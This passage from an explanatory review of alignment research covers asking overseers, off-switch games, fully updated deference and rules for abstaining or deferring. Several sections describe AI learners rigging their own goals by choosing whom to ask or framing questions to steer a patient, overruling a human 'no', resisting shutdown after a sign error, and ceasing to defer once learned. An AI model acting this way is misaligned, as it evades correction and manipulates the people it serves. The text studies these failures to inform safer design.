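If the overseer can answer nothing, the two terms are equal for every question, so the gain is always zero and any penalty for asking stops the learner from asking at all. That is sensible, but the learner also stops asking once it has learned everything. The two cases differ in H(w), the remaining uncertainty about values, which is close to zero if the learner has learned everything and as high as ever if the overseer could not help. A learner that stops asking should therefore report how much uncertainty is left, because people may otherwise mistake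 its silence for confidence.

The rule also covers only questions to the overseer about values, so a blood test may still be worth doing when no such question is worth asking. The number of bits an answer provides doesn't reflect the stakes, so an answer about a preferred brand of painkiller can count for as much as one about an irreversible operation. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (2021) describes a similar weakness in ordinary machine learning, where selecting data by information gain favoured unusual points that did little to improve the predictions that mattered.

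The proof is also limited because it adds up the gains from a list of questions fixed in advance. A learner that chooses its second question after hearing the first answer can sometimes do better. Suppose a patient has one favourite activity out of four, and might be willing to risk an operation to keep it. Asking for the favourite yields 2 bits and costs 2.1. Asking "Is hiking your favourite, and would you risk the operation for it?" yields only 0.54 bits, because seven in eight patients would say no, and costs 0.6. Each question alone costs more than it yields, so the rule stops without asking either. But once the learner knows the favourite, the matching second question yields a full bit, so the pair yields 3 bits for 2.7.

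In a later article, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) drop a related claim for much the same reason. They had argued that picking the best single question each time comes close to the best possible sequence of questions, but information gain lacks the mathematical property this requires. They keep the stopping rule. The exception doesn't affect an overseer who only guesses, because no earlier answer can make a guess informative.

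### Tests with simulated and real users

The 2019 experiments used 100 simulated users with random values and four tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into baskets. The learner found the users' values faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks. The users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially to the early questions.

The researchers then recruited 15 people for two of the simulated tasks and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions.

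Some simulations added an "about equal" answer. In the model, people give this answer when they cannot perceive the difference in value. At the chosen setting, they would give it 46% of the time when comparing two identical options. Allowing this answer reduced wrong answers, and in three of the four tasks the "about equal" answers themselves also helped the learner. However, the learner always interprets them as a small difference in value, even when the overseer cannot tell which option is better.

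Other work confirms that people struggle with similar options. In a test for *DAPPER* (2025), people could not tell apart around 60% of the most similar pairs of robot behaviours. When they stated a preference, it was correct more than 80% of the time, and always correct once the options differed enough. *CLARIFY* (2025) studied labellers who skip unclear pairs. Skipping made several standard methods perform worse, while a method that selected clearer pairs performed best on most tasks.

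*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combines information gain with a diagnosis of what earlier teaching missed. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a knife across a kitchen may steer carefully around the stove but pay no attention to where the blade points. The robot keeps what the demonstrations taught about the stove, discards what they seemed to show about the blade, and assumes that irrelevant objects do not matter. It then uses information gain to choose a question, and asks about the blade.

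In simulation, these corrected starting beliefs raised the reward by an average of 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a setting where the simulated teacher had neglected two aspects of the task. None of these gains came from explanations, the second part of the method, in which the robot names the aspect it is unsure about and asks the person to focus on it.

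A study with 12 people tested both parts. Each improved what the robot had learned after ten questions, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But in simulations with one neglected aspect, their benefit peaked early and then declined, because answers about the blade alone do not show how to weigh it against the stove. One participant was likewise unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

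The researchers told participants what the robot should care about and gave the robot the correct list of neglected aspects. The study therefore shows that explanations help people who know the answer and need to direct their attention, but it did not test people who don't know the answer.

### Choosing whom to ask

When several overseers are available, the learner can also choose which one to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) show in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that the most reliable overseer is not always the best choice. Suppose the learner knows that option A is better than option B, but not whether the gap is one point or three. A perfectly reliable overseer picks A in both cases, so the answer gives no information about the size of the gap. An overseer with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is one point and 95% if it is three, so each answer gives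 about 0.07 bits of information about the gap. An overseer with β = 0 picks at random, so the answer gives no information either.

They simulated 21 overseers, with β from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants. Choosing the overseer whose answer should most reduce the learner's error worked better than always asking the most reliable one or picking one at random. The learner first consulted reliable overseers to find out which features were good or bad, then noisier ones to find out how good or bad they were.

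In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) add a penalty for each question and let the learner act instead of asking. In their example, a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which types of paper are relevant. One conference has mostly applied papers and another mostly benchmark papers. If applied papers are worth 8 and benchmark papers 5, the first conference is better, but if applied papers are worth only 6, the second is. Applied papers rank higher in both cases, so even a professor who never errs cannot show which conference is better by ranking the two types.

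The researchers ran 20 such tasks 25 times each, for 1,000 steps. A learner that planned when and whom to ask earned more than learners that asked for a fixed period and then stopped. When the planning learner could choose only when to ask and got a random professor, it typically failed to find the best conference.

Noise helps only in moderation, though. The middle professor in the example has a β of 0.01 and would prefer applied papers 50.75% of the time in the first case and 50.25% in the second. Distinguishing the two cases using that professor's answers alone would take tens of thousands of questions.

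Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner is given each overseer's β, while Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate it from preference data. *REALM* (2026) estimates reliability during training without access to correct answers. It ranked the annotators correctly in all 15 tests, but its estimates were poor on a dataset with only two options per question, where it estimated 0.28 for an annotator whose true reliability was 0.9. Since most preference questions have two options, a learner may rank its overseers correctly but still misjudge how reliable each one is.

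Freedman and colleagues' limits on the number of questions are informative only if at least one overseer has a β above zero, and with shared ignorance there may be no such overseer. Both papers also assume that all overseers want the same thing. If they don't, the learner's choice of whom to ask may also determine which values it learns.

### When asking creates the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. A child with the banker's goal scores 10 for becoming a banker, and a child with the doctor's goal scores 1 for becoming a doctor. The child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants the highest score asks the mother, and so picks the goal instead of learning it. The child would still ask her if doing so lowered the score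 by one point under either goal, because the remaining 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father.

A learning process is unriggable if the learner's actions cannot change the goal it expects, on average, to end up with. Let m be the child's probability that the mother would say "banker" and f the probability that the father would. When the child has to ask one of them, the process is unriggable if m = f. Here m is 1 and f is 0, so the child can rig it.

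Unriggable processes can still go wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to make that colour win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals so that it will instead aim for the colour it isn't playing to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the program will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues define a stricter standard, uninfluenceable learning, in which the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner's actions cannot change. If both parents are certain to agree, for example, asking either one only reveals what the goal already was.

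They tested this in a small grid world where each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the mother stands further away than the father. The mother's answer counts as correct. Until the learner asks, it gives each goal a probability of one half.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Score it expects | True score | Score of an uninfluenceable learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear what it already knows | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
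| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently and with even odds | Asks the father because he is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the learner stays unsure on purpose, because a 50% chance that the banker's reward is correct gives it a higher expected reward than certainty that the doctor's is.

Overseer ignorance makes rigging easier. Suppose a patient has never weighed pain against mobility and would choose the operation 80% of the time if the assistant describes the successes first, but 40% of the time if it describes the harms first. The two ways of asking correspond to the two parents. An assistant that expects a higher score from operating will start with the successes. An assistant that picks questions only for information gain has no such motive, but if the patient answers firmly, it will treat the improvised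 answer as a report of settled values.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose learning from the answer the overseer would have given without the learner's influence. They compare this to telling a machine to pursue the goal someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the machine on. The machine can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. The last column of the table comes from a learner of this kind, whose goal is whatever the mother would have said if the learner had walked straight to her.

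This requires designers to decide in advance whose answer counts and under what conditions. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. In the patient's case, the designers could settle on a neutral description of the operation beforehand and use the patient's answer to that description. The assistant could no longer steer the choice, but the patient might still be guessing.

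## When deferring to the overseer helps

A learner that defers proposes an action and lets the overseer allow or block it, whereas a learner that asks a question still makes the decision itself. Some reasons to defer don't depend on what the overseer knows. But the overseer's decision can improve the outcome only if it draws on something the learner doesn't know, so deferral seems to lose this benefit when the ignorance is shared.

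### Assistance games and the off-switch game

In an assistance game, a human and a machine receive the same payoff, but at the start only the human knows what it depends on. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, name three principles behind the design: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and it ultimately learns about them from human behaviour. Exact solutions are usually too hard to compute, but *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, which helps effectively in the building game Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

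These games mainly represent the machine's uncertainty about what the human wants. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that an assistant should also stay uncertain about the person's condition and about how that person understands the situation. The basic version of these games does not cover, for example, a doctor who knows what she wants but has misread a scan.

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game about deferral, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, introduced. A machine has three options. It can carry out an action whose value to the human, U, it does not know. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and then the human either lets it go ahead (worth U) or switches the machine off (worth 0). The gain from deferring is the value of waiting minus the value of the machine's best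 option without the human:

gain = average of [U × P(human allows the action)] − max(average of U, 0).

If the human knows U and allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0. The gain from waiting is then the smaller of the average harm the human prevents and the average benefit the human lets through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this gain is never negative and is positive whenever the machine thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible, so even a machine that is 99% sure of its plan gains a little by waiting. They compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is the human's decision, which reveals whether U is positive.

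### What the doctor's decision is worth

For the irreversible operation, U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, so operating without waiting for the doctor is worth 2. If the doctor knows how the operation will turn out, she allows it only when it will succeed. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the gain is 6 − 2 = 4.

A rational doctor who knows no more than the assistant does the same calculation, gets 2 and always approves, so deferring to her is also worth 2 and gains nothing. A doctor who decides by flipping a coin approves half the time, so deferring to her is worth 1, a loss of 1.

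Most doctors know something, but not everything. Suppose that a doctor follows a signal, such as her reading of a blood test, that is right with probability q whether the operation would succeed or fail. She approves a fraction q of the good operations and a fraction 1 − q of the bad ones, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × q − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − q) = 10q − 4.

Subtracting the 2 from operating at once gives

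gain = 10q − 6.

Her decision helps only if q is above 0.6.

| Doctor | Value of deferring | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the outcome | 6 | +4 |
| Follows a signal that is right 80% of the time | 4 | +2 |
| Follows a signal that is right 60% of the time | 2 | 0 |
| Rational, but knows no more than the assistant | 2 | 0 |
| Follows a signal that is right 55% of the time | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Flips a coin | 1 | −1 |

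Deferring helps when the doctor is more likely to be right than the assistant. If the assistant gives the operation a probability p of success, and p is at least 0.5, the gain from deferring is 10(q − p), where q is the doctor's chance of being right. The more confident the assistant is, the more accurate the doctor must be for deferring to help. Statistical deferral rules estimate these accuracies from past cases.

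The doctor whose signal is right 55% of the time does harm because she trusts it too much. If she weighed it against the 60% chance of success, she would approve even after an unfavorable signal, and the gain from deferring to her would be 0. An assistant can also avoid this harm by asking without deferring, since it can then ignore a weak answer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for humans who make mistakes. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

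gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if interruptions came at random. When an overseer's decisions are unrelated to U, S is zero, and the gain cannot be positive however uncertain the machine is. The operation's value does not follow a bell curve, but the second term still gives the correct loss for such overseers. It is 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the coin-flipping doctor and 2 × 0 = 0 for the rational doctor who always approves.

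They model mistakes with the noisy-choice formula, in which errors become rare when much is at stake. With β at 0.1, a doctor who knows the outcome of the operation decides correctly 73% of the time, for a gain of 1.3. If ten times as much were at stake, she would almost never be wrong. But higher stakes don't make a doctor who cannot read the scan more accurate, so a learner that treats ignorance as noise will overestimate the benefit of deferring to her.

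A machine should not defer to every overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. Designers also should not try to secure deference by making a machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched what it could really know. Pushing it to defer more made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

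### When each party knows something different

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and give each party its own observations. They prove that if one party's observations add nothing about the situation to what the other party already observes, the other party can make every decision alone without loss.

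Suppose a program sees a scan, and a doctor sees the same scan and the patient's history. The program's observations add nothing to the doctor's, so it can always defer. If the program instead sees everything the doctor sees, plus earlier scans, it never needs to defer. The patient's wishes are also part of the situation, so a doctor who has talked to the patient may know something that no scan contains.

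The result holds even if neither party knows the whole situation, so it also covers shared ignorance. When the doctor and the assistant have the same information, both sets of observations are redundant and either party can decide, which is why the table shows zero gain. That figure assumes that using the doctor's time doesn't reduce the payoff, an assumption Garber and colleagues say is necessary for the main results of the original game. If a review reduces the payoff by 1, deferring to the fully informed doctor still gains 3, but deferring to the rational doctor who knows no more than the assistant loses 1.

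The problem is more complicated when each party knows something the other doesn't. In the file-deletion game, a user wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
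|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 blocks the code, because running it would be worth −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 allows it, because running it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is 1. The assistant can raise this to 7/4 by running legacy code at once and waiting only with modern code. Running legacy code at once is worth 1 on average. If the assistant waits instead, the user blocks the legacy code on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails, for an average of −0.5.

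The assistant could do better still by telling the user which code it has, because the user could then decide every case correctly, for a payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that if the assistant can communicate everything it observes, the human can make all the decisions, so deferral becomes safe again once the assistant shares the relevant facts that only it knew.

Giving the human more information without this communication can have the opposite effect. One variant of the game has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

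| Value of running the code | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the user sees only the first digit of the version number, they block the code on both 1.0 and 1.1 and allow it on 2.0. The assistant then does best by always waiting, for a payoff of 1. When the user sees the full number, the best payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant waits only with type B and runs type A directly.

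A user who recognises version 1.1 starts to allow code on it, because the two types are worth 0.5 there on average. This is right for type B but wrong for type A. With type A, the average value of waiting falls from 1 to 1/3, below the 2/3 from running the code directly. The extra information improves the user's decisions overall but makes them worse for type A, and the assistant can tell when it has type A.

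Garber and colleagues also show that an assistant may defer less when it is less informed, or when it can send more messages but still can't convey everything it knows. In all of these examples, the human is perfectly rational and the assistant shares the human's goal. Training doctors better, or giving them more data, will therefore not automatically make a well-designed assistant defer to them more, though the examples don't show how often such cases arise in practice.

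### Misleading answers and unwanted information

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why a machine might not defer even if it is uncertain about what people want.

A machine may refuse to defer because it does not value information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never hurts on average, but his proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Designers might prefer a machine that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do, and such a machine may avoid information because it could be misleading. At the extreme, an assistant that ranks options only by their worst outcome would rather do nothing than defer to a doctor who is right 90% of the time, because she will sometimes approve a harmful operation. Exact updating is also computationally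 intractable in general, so a realistic machine should allow for errors in its own reasoning. Neth points out that any such doubt can make it rational, in some situations, to refuse free information.

The other reason is that the human's answer may not reflect what the human really wants. In Neth's example, a robot considers booking a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking without asking is worth 40. There is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel, in which case it is worth 45 on average, and a 10% chance that she would not, in which case it is worth −5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth

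0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε.

This is more than 40 only if ε is below about 1.2%. Alice might err more often than that because she misspeaks, is being polite or deceives herself. If her error rate were 2%, the robot would book the hotel without asking. Even if it heard her say no, it would still make the booking, because a roughly 16% chance of a large gain would outweigh the more likely small loss, for an expected value of about +2.8.

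If the robot has good grounds for being 90% sure, overruling a slightly unreliable "no" is the better bet, and Neth accepts this for a robot with reasonable starting beliefs. But the approach was supposed to work without anyone having to write down human values correctly, and correct starting beliefs about those values are presumably just as hard to write down. Neth's other example is a machine confident in a plan against climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. Most people would want it to ask first, however confident it was.

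### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of other sources as a third condition on deference, in addition to the machine's uncertainty being well calibrated and the human's decisions being informative.

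Eliezer Yudkowsky and his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have developed this point into a general objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. The article *updated deference* describes a machine that considers several possible goals and believes that humans know the right one. If they reach for the off switch, the machine should conclude that its current guess is wrong, and it may do better to let them take over than to guess again. But it would expect to do even better by staying on, learning everything that humans can reveal about the right goal, and then pursuing that goal itself. After it has learned this, it has no reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist being switched off.

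In the running example, deferring to a doctor who is right 90% of the time is worth 5. An assistant might study her past decisions and the test results until it could predict the outcome with 95% accuracy. Acting alone would then be worth 5.5, which is 0.5 more than deferring.

*Updated deference* also considers whether one could stop the machine from learning so much. But if human behaviour revealed nothing about the right goal, the machine would have no reason to expect humans to pursue that goal. And if no observation can resolve the machine's uncertainty, it averages over the possibilities and acts as though the average were its fixed goal.

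Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, and Yudkowsky debated the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In the article's example, a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour asks for the colour and then no longer needs the humans. Russell replied that a machine could become this certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had ruled out all the better ones from the start. With a broad range of possible goals, it would act cautiously and ask permission for as long as it had more to learn. If its final goal were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

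Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops asking when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects that any learning rule people can currently write down would lead the machine to values far from human ones. According to the article, the disagreement is about whether the machine can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

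The objection is right that the value of information gives the learner only a temporary reason to defer. Losing that reason is harmless if the learner's model is sound, because by then the learner has learned what the overseer knows, but if the model is wrong, the learner will stop deferring just when people need it to defer.

### When the learner's model is wrong

The formula for the operation shows how this can happen. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure of success, but the true probability is 60%, and the doctor is right 80% of the time. The assistant calculates a gain from deferring of 10 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −1, so it operates without waiting. The true gain would have been 10 × (0.8 − 0.6) = +2.

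*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programming error has the same effect. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, an error flips a sign, and the machine calculates +54 instead of −50. It then takes the risky action whatever the human orders, even if the order is to shut down. The −50 outcome occurs in 5% of all cases, for an average loss of 2.5, while the human can never gain more than 2. The machine is uncertain about what the human wants, but it assigns no probability to a flipped sign.

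Errors can also come from what the model leaves out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step, estimates the human's preferences from all the orders so far and may disobey. If its model is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the human makes mistakes. In simulations, though, a robot whose model lacked features the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, an assistant with no concept of a patient's fear of hospitals may treat a refusal of surgery as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

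Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to obey. With the right features, the estimate should nearly always do so. If it often doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. Milli and colleagues advise erring on the side of obedience until models are better.

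A machine can be beyond correction even if its list of possible goals is complete. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, a person building the first shape alone would have to place a block on the side, while a person building the second could place it on the side or on top. If the robot gives the first shape a probability b and sees a block on the side, its new probability is

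2b / (1 + b).

When b is 0.25, this is only 0.4, so the robot still thinks the second shape is more likely and finishes it. A block on top would also lead it to finish the second shape, so the human cannot get the first shape built if b is below one third.

The robot can solve this by interpreting each move as a deliberate signal. A person who wanted the second shape would place the block on top, because that leaves less doubt, so a block on the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in games where such signals can separate all the goals, this robot learns the goal in one step regardless of its initial beliefs. The method makes it easier for people to correct a learner, but it requires a human who knows the goal, so it would not work with a doctor who does not know whether to operate.

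### Deferring as a rule

If a learner's calculations can be wrong, engineers may want it to obey a stop order without first calculating whether obeying is worthwhile. In Carey's game, they could hard-code the learner to shut down on command. The human would then order the safe action and shut the learner down if it took the risky one, for an average payoff of 0.9. This approach relies on one small component working correctly rather than the whole model of human values.

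Hard-coding fails, however, if the machine can avoid the situation in which the button works. Carey also tried giving the machine as much reward for shutting down as it would otherwise expect to get. This worked when avoiding the button left the machine slightly worse off, but failed when it left the machine slightly better off.

Later proposals rank obedience above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that simply maximises a single reward cannot meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction across a broad class of situations. The paper therefore gives the agent separate safety rewards, which take priority over the task reward. Benavoli and colleagues similarly let a shutdown instruction outrank any task, however valuable.

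Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* proposes a more ambitious goal, a machine that regards itself as unfinished and possibly flawed in ways that its own probabilities don't capture. It would submit a plan for review even after calculating that the review was unnecessary, because the calculation might be wrong too. Nobody has a working formal version of this idea. Formalizing it is difficult because a standard decision-maker turns any doubt it can represent into one more probability and averages over it.

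An assistant that always defers loses 1 whenever the doctor decides by coin flip. If the doctor is rational but knows no more than the assistant, always deferring has no downside except the time it takes her. It still protects the patient if the assistant has misjudged how much the two of them know, unless she approves whatever the assistant proposes.

### When people cannot find out what they want

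The hardest case for the argument from information is a person who is unsure of their own values and has no way to learn more. Suppose a patient does not know whether she could live happily with the result of the operation, and could not find out in advance through any conversation or trial. If she and the assistant both put the chance at 60%, an assistant that maximises expected value acts on the average of 2 exactly as it would on a known value of 2. Her decision would give the assistant no new information, so it has no reason to leave the decision to her.

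If she can still learn, for example by talking to former patients, her decision becomes informative again. But then the assistant may have a reason to influence what she learns, as in Armstrong and colleagues' example of a child who chose which parent to ask about a career.

The argument also assumes that averaging is the right response to uncertainty about values. Benavoli and colleagues consider people with incomplete preferences, who cannot rank some options. In one of their examples, an option scores 9.47 on one scale and 3.05 on another, while a second option scores 9.10 and 8.88. Neither is better on both scales, so a person with no exchange rate between the scales cannot choose. For the patient, the scales might be freedom from pain and mobility. To average them, the assistant would have to invent an exchange rate that she doesn't have.

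Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the machine, because she may choose differently the next time. In the off-switch game, apparent irrationality is a reason for the machine not to defer. An assistant could therefore stop deferring to a patient just because a questionnaire did not let her answer "I can't compare these". They propose allowing that answer and learning several scales instead of one. They also prove that when people's choices are noisy, a machine will stay under human supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about their values instead of outputting a single best estimate.

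When neither option is better, who should decide is partly a question of authority. A patient may reasonably insist on making a decision about her own body even if she is no better informed than a program. Garber and colleagues leave room for this by noting that the payoff in their game may not capture everything the human cares about. If having a person rather than a program decide is worth v to the patient, the gain from deferring to the doctor who follows a signal becomes 10q − 6 + v. If v is 1, deferring to that doctor helps whenever the signal is better than a coin flip, and deferring to the rational doctor who knows no more than the assistant gains 1 instead of 0.

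Another reason to defer is that someone has to explain the decision to the patient and answer for it if the operation goes wrong, and hospitals already have ways of holding a doctor responsible. But it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a risk the assistant did not mention. She may also take the proposal as a sign that the assistant has evidence for it. When the assistant defers because neither of them knows, it should therefore report the 40% chance of lasting harm and say that it has no further evidence, so she can order another test or wait if the patient's condition allows.

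## Rules for answering, abstaining and handing over

If neither the assistant nor the doctor can tell whether an operation will succeed, handing the decision to the doctor helps little. The assistant can instead abstain, so that it gives no advice and nobody else decides in its place. To choose between answering, abstaining and handing over, it has to estimate the downsides of each.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

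The oldest rule covers only answering and abstaining. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces it to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, give the general form, which is to abstain if the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds a fixed loss for abstaining. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the expected loss is the chance of being wrong. With an abstention loss of 0.3, a model answers only when it is at least 70% likely to be right.

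Learning to defer replaces abstention with an expert who takes over. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the ideal rule, which hands case x to the expert if

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(model's most likely answer is right | x).

Both probabilities refer to the same case. A doctor who is less accurate than the model overall should still get the cases where she is more accurate, for example because she has talked to the patient.

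Neither rule handles shared ignorance well. Under Chow's rule, the system abstains without checking whether the doctor would know the answer. Under the deferral rule, either the system or the doctor always gets the case, even if both will probably get it wrong. In *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts*, Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) choose between a statistical method and an expert to decide which of two variables causes the other. Because the choice cannot change the loss when both are right or both are wrong, they leave those cases out of the training data. That makes sense for a two-way choice, but a system trained this way never learns to recognise a case that neither can solve.

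### The three-way rule

A combined rule picks the cheapest of three options:

- answering, which costs the model's chance of error;
- handing over, which costs the expert's chance of error plus a handover cost;
- abstaining, which has a fixed cost.

The handover cost covers the expert's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes such a fixed term in the cost of consulting an expert. The rule works as follows when the abstention cost is 0.3 and the handover cost is 0.05.

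| Model right | Expert right | Cost of answering | Cost of handing over | Cost of abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Abstain |
| 60% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Hand over |
| 90% | 55% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Answer |

Abstaining has the lowest expected penalty whenever the model is less than 70% likely to be right and the expert less than 75%. Under this rule, these cases count as shared ignorance. The limits depend on the penalties. If the penalty for abstaining were only 0.1, they would rise to 90% and 95%, and the system would abstain on many cases that the doctor could have judged fairly well.

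The first row fits the operation that succeeds with probability 0.6. A mistake in either direction loses 10 points, so a penalty of 0.3 for abstaining corresponds to 3 points. But if abstaining leaves the patient without surgery, it has the same effect as advising against the operation, which is the wrong choice 60% of the time. The penalty should then be 0.6, and recommending the operation is better. A penalty of 0.3 is realistic only if abstaining leads to something better than a plain "no", such as a later decision with more information.

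The rule also leaves out what the two parties could achieve together. Suppose that the model and the doctor are each right 69% of the time about a yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. Under the rule, the assistant abstains, for a loss of 0.3. But the two agree in 57% of cases, and when they agree they are right 83% of the time. If the assistant consults the doctor, which adds a loss of 0.05, then answers when they agree and abstains otherwise, the average total loss falls to about 0.27.

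*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) estimates the three costs from cases with several independent labels, using the higher-order calibration of Ahdritz and colleagues. The three groups of scans that all get a 50% prediction show why the extra labels matter. Suppose that handing over means asking one doctor, and that an answer counts as wrong if another doctor would disagree with it.

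| Group | Cost of answering | Cost of handing over | Cost of abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Abstain |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.30 | Hand over |
| Clear | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 | Hand over |

Under Chow's rule, the AI would abstain in all three groups. Sending every uncertain case to a doctor would waste her time on the ambiguous scans.

The saved label statistics don't depend on the penalties, so a hospital could change the handover penalty without retraining. Peale and colleagues prove that, for any penalties, their method does almost as well as the best rule based only on the model's prediction, if the calibration is accurate. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with several human labels each, they fixed the handover penalty at 0.05 and varied the abstention penalty from 0.1 to 0.8. The three-way rule had a lower total penalty than rules limited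 to two of the options.

Splitting the uncertainty helped less than the theory might suggest. It clearly helped on artificial data, when the only choice was between answering and handing over. On SNLI and two other real datasets, the cases with the most total uncertainty were mostly also the ones people disagreed about most. Once the researchers calibrated the models, handing over the cases with the most total uncertainty worked about as well as handing over those with the most reducible uncertainty. The method also assumes that the expert is stronger than the model, so it doesn't cover a doctor and a program that are each better at different cases.

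### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain, ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. In ambiguity rejection, the model has seen similar cases but cannot work out the right answer from them, for example because their labels conflict. In novelty rejection, the case is too different from anything in the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the same two categories.

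Ambiguity is usually a sign that the overseer doesn't know the answer, so the assistant should abstain or look for new facts. The assistant should hand a novel case over to the overseer, because novelty usually suggests that the assistant is the one who doesn't know.

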